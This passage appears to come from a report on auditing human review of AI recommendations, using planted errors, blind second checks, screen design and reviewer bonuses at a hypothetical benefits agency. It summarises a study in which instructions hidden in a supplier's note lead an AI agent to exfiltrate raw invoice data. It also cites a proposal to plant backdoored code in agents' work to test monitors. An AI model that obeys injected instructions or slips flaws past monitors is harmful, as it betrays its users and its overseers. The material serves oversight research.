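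Forms are an even weaker test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of items an auditor might tick, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the reviewer knows that people tend to trust AI too much. An organisation could satisfy both even if its reviewers caught no errors. A form for each file is little better, because a reviewer can tick five boxes in a few seconds. Langer and colleagues describe an alternative, measuring whether people detect and override wrong outputs. They concede that this takes expertise and money, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another.

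Before testing the reviewers, an auditor should confirm that a rejection has any effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends observing whether a rejection blocks every route to the action and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. At the agency, someone could reject a test file and see whether the payment changes anyway.

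### Decision times and opened documents

The system usually records when a reviewer opened a file and when they decided. The auditor compares the time between the two with the shortest time in which someone could do the full check. The agency's 12 minutes is an average, so the auditor should time several good reviewers and use the fastest time, perhaps eight minutes. A reviewer who approved a file after 40 seconds can't have read the bank statement properly.

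This comparison should include only approvals, because a reviewer who finds a wrong address can properly reject the file after ten seconds but has to make all five checks to approve it. The auditor should also look at the spread of times, because selective review and a quick look at every file can produce the same average.

Records of which documents reviewers opened are more specific. If reviewers opened the cited document in 6% of files, they made check (d) on at most 6% of files. They may have caught more than 6% of the type (d) errors, but only if something led them to open the document in the files that had those errors.

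Logs can prove that a reviewer skipped a check, but not that they did it, because a reviewer may open a bank statement without reading it. Once reviewers learn that managers count opened documents, they have a reason to do this.

### Finding the features that move decisions

Policy capturing is a statistical method for inferring someone's rule from a record of their decisions. It comes from psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people judge something they can't observe directly using cues that are imperfectly related to it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of doctors who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would survive. Researchers then compared the estimates with how long the patients lived.

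The method fits two regressions to the same cues. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* writes them as

*Y*ₑ = Σ βₑ,ⱼ*X*ⱼ + εₑ

*Y*ᵢ = Σ βᵢ,ⱼ*X*ⱼ + εᵢ

where *Y*ₑ is the truth, *Y*ᵢ is the person's judgment and *X*ⱼ is the value of cue *j*. The weight βₑ,ⱼ measures how strongly the cue is related to the truth, βᵢ,ⱼ measures how strongly it is related to the person's judgment, and the ε terms are whatever the cues leave unexplained. Comparing the two sets of weights shows which cues the person neglects or overuses. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the method to nurses' judgments of patients' risk.

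At the agency, *Y*ₑ is whether the recommendation is right, *Y*ᵢ is whether the reviewer approved it, and each *X*ⱼ is whether the file passes one of the five checks. Because the outcomes are yes-or-no, the auditor would use a logistic regression, whose weights have much the same meaning. Failing any check should make approval much less likely. If only the weight on check (a) is large, the review has probably shrunk to that check.

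The agency would need a lot of data for this. A computer can record whether each file passes (a) and (b), but a person has to do the slow checks to fill in the other columns. Faults are also so rare that a set of 600 fully checked files contains about one wrong address, far too few to estimate a weight. The method works better for features that vary from file to file, such as the length of the AI's summary. If longer summaries get more approvals whether or not they are right, reviewers are responding to appearance.

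Policy capturing can also fail when features are correlated. Suppose claimants who have moved house often have outdated documents too. In a set of 100 files, 45 have both a wrong address and a faulty document, 45 have neither, five have only the wrong address, and five have only the faulty document. A reviewer rejects every file with a wrong address and never opens a document. An auditor who looked only at the documents would find that the reviewer rejected 45 of the 50 files with a faulty document and only five of the 50 without, so the reviewer would seem to read documents carefully.

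Including both features in the regression helps, but only the ten files with a single fault can separate their effects. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Here *r* is 0.8, so the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many files for the same precision. If the two faults always occurred together, the regression couldn't separate their effects with any number of files.

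### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can remove the correlation by making matched files, starting with a sound file and altering two copies. One copy has a wrong address but is otherwise identical. The other has the right address, but its bank statement shows £2,000 where the AI reports £20,000. The auditor randomly assigns the three versions to different reviewers so that nobody sees the same case twice.

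Suppose the auditor does this with 40 files. Reviewers approve 39 of the unaltered versions, 3 of the versions with a wrong address, and 38 of the versions with a contradictory bank statement. The address clearly changes their decisions, while the bank statement hardly does. Because the versions are otherwise the same, no other feature of the file can explain the difference.

The auditor can also change something that should make no difference, for example by rewriting a correct summary in clumsy English. If approvals fall, reviewers are judging by polish, and claimants with untidy files are worse off as a result. Singh and colleagues used this design in an experiment that varied whether developers saw a code revision labelled as AI-written.

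An altered file is a fair test only if a careful reviewer could find the fault. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can detect flaws in research designs, checks this by showing human experts the original and altered designs side by side and asking them to choose the sounder one. The experts then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. Two experienced officials could do the same with the agency's files. If they can't tell which version is worse even when comparing the two, a reviewer could miss the fault without skipping a check.

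### Planting errors of every type

An auditor can measure the catch rate directly by planting wrong recommendations in the ordinary queue and stopping any approved ones before they take effect. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands in permission prompts, but the published results don't divide the commands by the check that would have exposed them. To find out which check reviewers still do, the auditor has to plant errors that test each one.

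Suppose the agency plants 40 errors per check, 200 in all.

| Check | Caught, out of 40 | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval | Real errors a day | Expected catches a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Name and address match | 38 | 95% | 83% to 99% | 1 | 0.95 |
| (b) A document is cited | 10 | 25% | 14% to 40% | 2 | 0.50 |
| (c) The rule applies | 4 | 10% | 4% to 23% | 6 | 0.60 |
| (d) The document contains what the AI reports | 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% | 12 | 0.60 |
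| (e) Nothing else points the other way | 1 | 2.5% | 0% to 13% | 9 | 0.23 |

Reviewers caught 55 of the 200 plants, a raw catch rate of 27.5%. This figure is misleading because wrong addresses are a fifth of the plants but only a thirtieth of the AI's real errors. The auditor should weight each catch rate by how often that error occurs:

weighted catch rate = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the share of real errors that check *j* exposes and *c*ⱼ is the catch rate for that check. The expected catches add up to 2.88 of the 30 daily errors, or 9.6%. The raw rate is almost three times too high. If the auditor had planted only wrong addresses, it would have been 95%.

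The confidence intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation when a rate is near 0% or 100%:

[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

Here *x* is the number of planted errors caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96. The interval for (a) is far above the others, so the test clearly identifies the check that reviewers still do. The intervals for (c), (d) and (e) overlap too much to rank those checks, but their order matters little because reviewers miss most errors of all three types.

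Combining the five intervals gives a range of about 7% to 16% for the weighted catch rate. This range is a little too narrow because it assumes the agency knows the weights exactly. If the weights come from 30 errors found in a full check of 600 files, the true share of type (d) errors could be from 25% to 58%.

The number of plants needed depends on the question. To estimate a catch rate *c* to within *h* either way, the auditor needs roughly

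*n* = 1.96²*c*(1 − *c*)/*h*²

plants. That is 96 for a rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points. Far fewer will show whether reviewers usually make a check or usually skip it. Nine catches out of ten give an interval of 60% to 98%, and one out of ten gives 2% to 40%, so ten plants per check are a reasonable start. Later plants should go mainly to (d), which accounts for more than half of the uncertainty in the weighted rate.

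The auditor also needs the false rejection rate. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) evaluates software that decides whether to release AI answers to database questions. The software withheld many answers in which the researchers had planted errors, but also about a third to two fifths of the unaltered ones.

Before starting, the auditor has to decide what counts as a catch. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 fake cases that a Houston forensic laboratory slipped into its examiners' work. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out, but when a comparison had a definite answer, they called it inconclusive 40.3% of the time. The laboratory accepted those results because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. An agency reviewer might similarly pass a file to a supervisor without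 naming a fault. The auditor should count these referrals separately from catches, or reviewers could score well by referring everything.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have the longest record of planting errors in a working queue. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fictional one. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report that these images are usually added to 1% to 4% of bags. They analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

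The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could test whether screeners who caught more planted images also found more real items. Screeners found 79% of the items in these covert tests. The odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher for screeners whose catch rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher. Planted images therefore help distinguish good screeners from poor ones. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, and Buser and colleagues warn that a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean a screener would detect 90% of real threats.

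Rating individual reviewers takes many more plants than rating a review. Buser and colleagues use reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took an average of 214 images. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability *r*₂ of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*₁:

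*r*₂ = *kr*₁/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82. In the last half-year of the study, a test needed 189 images to reach even 0.7, probably because most screeners scored so well by then that their scores differed little.

Divided among eight reviewers, the agency's 200 plants come to 25 each, or five per check. That is too few to justify disciplining anyone, but the auditor should still look at the results by reviewer, because the ten catches for check (b) could all have come from two people who always make the check while the other six never do.

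Many planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of them. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags.

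### Planted errors in the review of AI

There is much less evidence from people who review AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents at the companies that develop them, and measuring what share gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers behind them. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but they report that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They note that US regulators already require such tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the tester knows.

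The closest experiment is *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An auditor should therefore plant errors of the same size as real ones, since a reviewer is more likely to notice £2,000 changed to £20,000 than to £2,600.

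Researchers have planted more errors for AI reviewers than for human ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may catch more omissions, but an auditor who only inserts mistakes would not find out. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer caught 40.7% of all planted errors but only 8.9% of those in citations. As at the agency, the overall rate did not show that the reviewer almost always failed one of the checks.

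### Objections to planting errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted files. Airports have this problem with their own tests, but the Houston laboratory shows that careful preparation can prevent most of it. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 fake samples between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognised only 51 of them as fake. The staff invented suspects with plausible names and addresses, used police packaging and sent the evidence through the police property room. The agency could base its planted files on errors found in an earlier full check, with the claimants' details changed. It could also let reviewers report files they think are planted, and see how often they suspect genuine ones.

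Even well-made planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In the database study, checks by an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI actually produced. A high catch rate is therefore weak evidence of a good review, while a low one is stronger evidence of a poor review, provided the planted errors were fair. Reviewers who recognised the errors as planted would have scored higher.

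Planting errors can also change the review being tested. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or O. Adding extra trials that contained a target helped students find the real targets, but only the letters used in the extra trials. An agency that planted only wrong addresses might therefore strengthen the one check that reviewers already make. The extra trials were a quarter of the total, so a few planted errors a day would probably have a smaller effect.

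Planted files also take time from real work. At 3% of the queue, or 18 a day, the agency would need about 11 working days to place all 200. Reviewing them at four minutes each would take 800 minutes, a third of one day's reviewing time. Preparing them at 15 minutes each might take another 50 hours. Using real errors instead would take far longer, because the agency would have to check about 24,000 files fully to find 40 genuine address errors. That would occupy all eight reviewers for 120 working days.

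The ethical objection is harder to answer. If a planted error escaped the test, a false diagnosis in a patient's record could lead to treatment, and a false name in a targeting queue could get someone killed. The Houston laboratory limits this danger by keeping its fake DNA profiles out of the national database. Planting errors also deceives staff. Managers can reduce the deception, as airports do, by announcing that they plant errors without revealing which files contain them. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among the options for organisations to consider.

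If a planted case could still do serious harm after reviewers miss it, the organisation shouldn't put one in the live queue. It can replay old cases with known outcomes in a separate copy of the system, but the reviewers will know they are taking a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones, so a replay will probably make the reviewers look more accurate than they are in live work. The organisation can avoid fake cases by having someone review real ones twice.

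### A blind second check

In a blind second check, another reviewer does the full check on a random sample of real files without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Firearms examiners in Houston normally see a colleague's conclusions when they verify a case, but the laboratory hides them in a blind verification. The EDPS recommends parallel assessments because a second reviewer who knows the first answer may simply adopt it. At the agency, the second reviewer should also check the documents before seeing the AI's recommendation.

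Suppose the agency's reviewers decide 6,000 files in ten days. They reject 29, all correctly, and approve 5,971. Second reviewers then make the full check on 200 of the approved files, which takes 40 hours, and find that nine (4.5%) are wrong. If the same share of all the approved files is wrong, reviewers missed about 269 errors. Their catch rate is

29/(29 + 269) = 9.7%,

with a range of roughly 6% to 17%. This agrees well with the estimate from the plants, and it is stronger evidence because the errors are real and occur in their natural proportions. But nine errors are too few to show reliably which checks reviewers skip, so the agency still needs plants or matched files to find that out.

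Second reviewers need the full 12 minutes. With only four, they would probably skip the same checks as the first reviewers and agree with them on nearly everything. If the AI and the file both have the same outdated balance, even a full check won't reveal it, so someone has to contact the bank or the claimant to find those errors.

The EDPS points out that sampling after the decision may also come too late to prevent harm, and that people outside the sample get no correction. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high. An auditor who does this, for example by choosing more files in which the AI recommends stopping a payment, has to weight the results to match the ordinary mix of files before calculating a catch rate.

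## Redesigning the review so that the other checks are made

The benefits agency could make all five checks on every file if it added 16 reviewers or capped recommendations at 200 a day. If it can do neither, it can still catch more errors by changing which files reviewers check, what they see, how they divide the work, or what earns them a bonus. It may also find that some decisions don't need a reviewer.

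### Spending the time where the errors are

The agency's eight reviewers have time to make either checks (a) to (c) on all 600 files or all five checks on 200. If they choose the 200 by risk, the result depends on how many of the day's 30 errors are in those files.

| What reviewers check | Errors caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| All 600 files, checks (a) to (c) only | 9 |
| 200 files chosen at random, all five checks | 10 |
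| The 200 riskiest files, if they contain 24 errors | 24 |
| The 200 riskiest files, if they contain 15 errors | 15 |
| The 200 riskiest files, if they contain 6 errors | 6 |

Even a mediocre ranking beats choosing files at random, but a bad one is worse than none. Ranking files by the AI's stated confidence could produce a bad one if the AI reports the same confidence when it misreads £2,000 as £20,000. Training the ranking on past rejections could too. If reviewers have been making only check (a), nearly all those rejections concern names and addresses, so the ranking would send them more files with wrong addresses. The agency should build the ranking from files that someone has checked in full.

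It should also keep checking a few low-ranked files, or it won't find out if the ranking fails. Suppose reviewers check the top 180 files each day and 20 chosen at random from the other 420. If the top 200 contain 24 errors each day, spread evenly among them, this catches about 22 a day instead of 24. After 20 working days, the reviewers will have checked 400 low-ranked files and should have found about eight errors in them if the ranking works as hoped, or about 20 if it is no better than chance.

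The best evidence for routing by risk comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. About 90% went to a single reader, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They did 44% less reading without raising significantly more false alarms, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Later results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* show 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group. That difference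 could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that radiologists saved time by missing more cancers.

The trial can't show how much of this came from routing, because the software also helped radiologists interpret the images. A radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram, whereas the agency would leave 400 files unread. The software ranked women by their risk of cancer, while the agency has to rank files by the risk that its own AI is wrong, which may be harder to predict.

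Review also takes less effort when the AI's errors are predictable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one that is equally reliable at everything. If the agency's AI failed mainly on handwritten letters, reviewers would know which cases to check closely.

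### Changing what the reviewer sees

A reviewer can make a check more easily if the evidence is already on the screen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests from AI agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the user's instruction and the earlier copying of the raw rows.

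Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in all, and half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
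| The same facts, with the relevant ones assembled into a statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

People with the fuller screens also rejected more safe requests, so some of the improvement came from greater caution. But they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Sensitivity (*d*′) works out to about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the assembled statement.

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log, but the gain from assembling the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved seven of 30 unsafe requests. The statement saved about five seconds per decision.

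Reviewing with the assembled statement takes longer. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 with the short description. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and people have less reason to read closely. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers might trust a statement that is wrong, and recommend testing this with deliberately faulty statements.

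At the agency, the screen could show the relevant line of the bank statement beside the AI's figure. If this cut check (d) from five minutes to one, checks (a) to (d) would take 3 minutes 40 seconds per file. The eight reviewers could then make all four checks on every file in 2,200 minutes and catch 21 errors a day instead of nine. This assumes the software finds the right line. If it displayed an old balance that matched the AI's figure, the reviewer would approve the error with more confidence. The display also wouldn't help with check (e), because a reviewer who sees one highlighted line has less reason to look for a contradictory letter elsewhere in the file.

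### When explanations help

Many AI systems already explain their answers, but people often remain just as likely to accept wrong ones. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that this happens because checking an explanation usually takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze and were shown an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong in a fifth of the test mazes.

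Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest, a 50 by 50 grid, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. When the researchers gave the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did with no explanation.

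A reviewer can see where a wrong path through a maze fails, but may not be able to see the error in an AI's reasons for stopping a payment. An explanation of why the claimant has too much money could be logical and still rest on a misread balance. A link to the exact line of the statement makes the balance easier to check, while a longer explanation only gives the reviewer more to read.

Later research mostly supports the idea that people check more when the AI's work is easy to inspect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which users verified a data analysis better when the AI divided it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. In another study it cites, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better.

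### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think first by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave correct advice 75% of the time.

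When the advice was wrong, people identified the right ingredient in 27% of answers under these designs, compared with 8% when they saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. The share of answers that followed the wrong advice fell from 64% to 48%. But people without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the designs removed only part of the harm. They also made no difference to overall accuracy (57% against 56%), and no single design was clearly better than the others. People tended to trust and prefer the systems with which they caught fewer errors, so an organisation that chose a design by asking reviewers which they liked might choose badly.

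Results from professional work are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three such designs failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who diagnosed a case before seeing the AI's suggestions did no better than doctors who saw them from the start, though the groups had only five and six doctors. In the experiment with secretly altered mammogram scores, radiologists followed the scores about as often whether they saw them before or after making their own reading.

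Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation would also take a benefits reviewer at least the 12 minutes of the full check, which would leave most files unread. The agency could require something narrower, such as having reviewers type in the balance from the bank statement before they see the AI's figure. A reviewer can't reliably do that without opening the statement, so this step would enforce check (d) in particular. It would also leave a record that is harder to fake than a tick. None of these studies tested such a partial version.

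### Giving each reviewer one criterion

Reviewers find more faults of a particular type when asked to look for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change with two security faults. The code wrote sensitive data to a log and protected passwords with an outdated method. Some participants received no special instructions, and the rest were told that the researchers were interested in security.

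| Instructions | Found the data leak | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Review the code for security | 46% | 61% |

One sentence of instruction therefore had a large effect, although more than half of those who received it still missed the data leak. Several participants who didn't receive it said they had been thinking about other things, such as whether the code was easy to read. The study didn't measure which other faults people missed while looking for security faults, so it doesn't show that a reviewer with a single criterion finds more faults overall.

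An organisation can avoid that trade-off by giving different criteria to different people. At the agency, five or six reviewers could make checks (a) to (c) on every file while the others made only check (d), on about 160 files a day. Together they would catch about 12 errors, as many as if all eight shared the work in the same proportions. But the reviewers assigned only check (d) could not skip it without doing none of their work, and the agency would notice more quickly if they skipped it, because their rejections would stop.

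Dividing the work takes extra time because each person has to open the file. If opening a file takes 30 seconds, having five people handle all 600 files instead of one adds 1,200 minutes a day, half the time the agency has. Splitting the checks between two groups adds much less.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each have a chance *q* of catching an error, and their misses are independent, together they catch it with probability

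1 − (1 − *q*)².

Two reviewers who each catch half the errors would together catch three quarters if their misses were independent, but they aren't independent if both reviewers drop the same check. Two agency reviewers who make only checks (a) to (c) would catch the same nine errors as one, at twice the cost. In Skitka's flight simulations, too, adding a second crew member didn't change how often people followed wrong instructions.

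Germany's breast screening programme used two specialist readers and still detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. With a coverage ratio of one third, the agency would do better to have the second person check files that nobody has checked in full.

### Why adding a checklist often fails

Writing the criteria down is the easiest remedy, but it often achieves little. Braz and colleagues gave two other groups of developers a security checklist and told them to look for security faults. One checklist was general, and the other covered only the faults that could occur in that code. Neither group found significantly more faults than the developers who had only the instruction. The researchers asked participants to work through every item, and the website warned them about any they skipped. Some still missed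 the outdated password method because they didn't know it was unsafe, and listing a topic on a checklist doesn't teach them that.

The largest test was in surgery. In a 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item safety checklist, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed (3.86% before and 3.82% after). These results are compatible with a modest benefit, up to about a 20% reduction in the odds of death, but they make an effect as large as the one in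 2009 very unlikely in Ontario.

Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, but those reports don't show whether staff made the checks. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. Staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as complete, but the video showed them completing 47%. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found that staff at another hospital filed the checklist in 93% of operations but filled in every item in only 22%.

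That paper also cites a study by van Klei and colleagues in which patients' odds of dying were 56% lower when staff had completed the whole checklist, but no lower when staff had left it incomplete. This suggests that the checks work when people make them, but staff may be more likely to finish a checklist when an operation is going well, which weakens the evidence.

Some hospitals have had better results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which a checklist introduced as part of a national safety programme was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues point out that the studies with effects close to those found in 2009 also included training for surgical teams or a wider set of safety measures. An organisation that adds a checklist to an AI review should therefore also give people the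 time and training to use it, and check afterwards that they used it.

### Paying reviewers when errors are rare

Reviewers may have time for a check and still find it not worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why this can be rational. Suppose a person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort worth λ to work out the answer independently. If *P*ₕ is the person's chance of being right and *P*ₐ is the AI's, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

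*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − λ/(γ + β).

If avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth a fifth of what is at stake, someone who would be right 90% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75% of the time.

The obvious remedy is a bonus for accuracy, but its cost grows as the AI improves. Suppose the agency pays *R* for each correct decision. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a wrong recommendation with probability *q*(*e*), at a personal cost of *c*(*e*). The final decision is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so the reviewer's expected net gain is

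*R*{1 − *p*[1 − *q*(*e*)]} − *c*(*e*).

The reviewer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. At that point,

*Rpq*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), so *R* = *c*′(*e*)/[*pq*′(*e*)].

To keep effort the same as *p* falls, the agency has to raise *R* in proportion to 1/*p*. Bastani and Cachon identified this problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extended their work by proving that no payment based only on the number of correct final decisions can avoid it, including bonuses for a perfect record and payments based on random spot checks. A well-designed scheme might slow the growth, but if reviewers value each extra pound equally, the cost must still rise at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*.

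Suppose a reviewer needs at least £1 to make a full check worth the effort, a full check catches every error, and a glance catches none. A bonus for each correct decision would then have to be at least £20 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, £100 at 1% and £1,000 at 0.1%. At 5%, the agency would pay £4,000 a day for 200 files, mostly for decisions the AI had already got right.

Yin and colleagues propose paying for planted errors instead, which they call sentinel tasks. If a share ρ of the files contains a planted error and the reviewer earns *b* for correcting one, the reviewer's best effort satisfies

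ρ*bq*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The bonus needed no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If 3% of files contain planted errors, a bonus of about £33 for each one caught would be enough. At 200 files a day, that comes to about £200 a day.

The agency could also pay only for real errors that a supervisor confirms, which the proof doesn't rule out. That would also cost £1 per file on average. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would earn a £1,000 bonus only about once in every 1,000 files. Reviewers who dislike such irregular pay may not make the effort. Planted errors allow smaller, more regular bonuses.

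The scheme works only if the planted errors cover all five checks and reviewers can find them only by making those checks. A bonus also won't give eight people enough time to do 600 full checks a day. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations, not on real reviewers, and the simulations assumed that people would respond to the payments as the model predicts.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on people, and the results show how easily a bonus can go wrong. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's advice. One group earned 6p per correct answer. Another earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they gave it without accepting the AI's answer. A third group earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they gave it without accepting the AI's answer and the AI had low confidence.

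| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus for any independent answer | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus for any independent answer made people look far more independent but slightly reduced their accuracy. Many read the AI's answer, chose to "solve" the photograph themselves, and then entered the same answer to collect the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on the photographs that people were better at than the AI. But those participants reported more mental effort and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs finished gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for those paid only for accuracy. The targeted bonus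 is therefore more useful where mistakes are serious than where volume matters most.

Ordinary payments for accuracy can still help when the AI errs often. In one of the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying for accuracy also made participants more willing to override an AI, but did little to restore their willingness to admit uncertainty. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised that to only 7%. An agency that relies on unsure reviewers to refer files to a supervisor may therefore get few referrals, even if it pays well for accuracy.

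### Removing the human step

If none of these changes works, the organisation has to consider whether the approval step is worth keeping. A person's review of each item is worth its cost if

*prH* > (1 − *p*)*fK* + *T*.

Here *p* is the AI's error rate, *r* is the share of errors that the person catches and no automatic check would, and *H* is the time that catching one saves. The false rejection rate is *f*, each false rejection wastes time *K*, and the review takes time *T*.

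Suppose the agency loses 600 minutes to each missed error and 60 to each false rejection. A reviewer who makes only check (a) spends ten seconds per file and saves an average of one minute, so even this limited review is worth having. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound files, the false rejections waste 1.14 minutes per file, and the agency would be better off without the review. If software compares the names and addresses, *r* falls to zero and the reviewer adds nothing.

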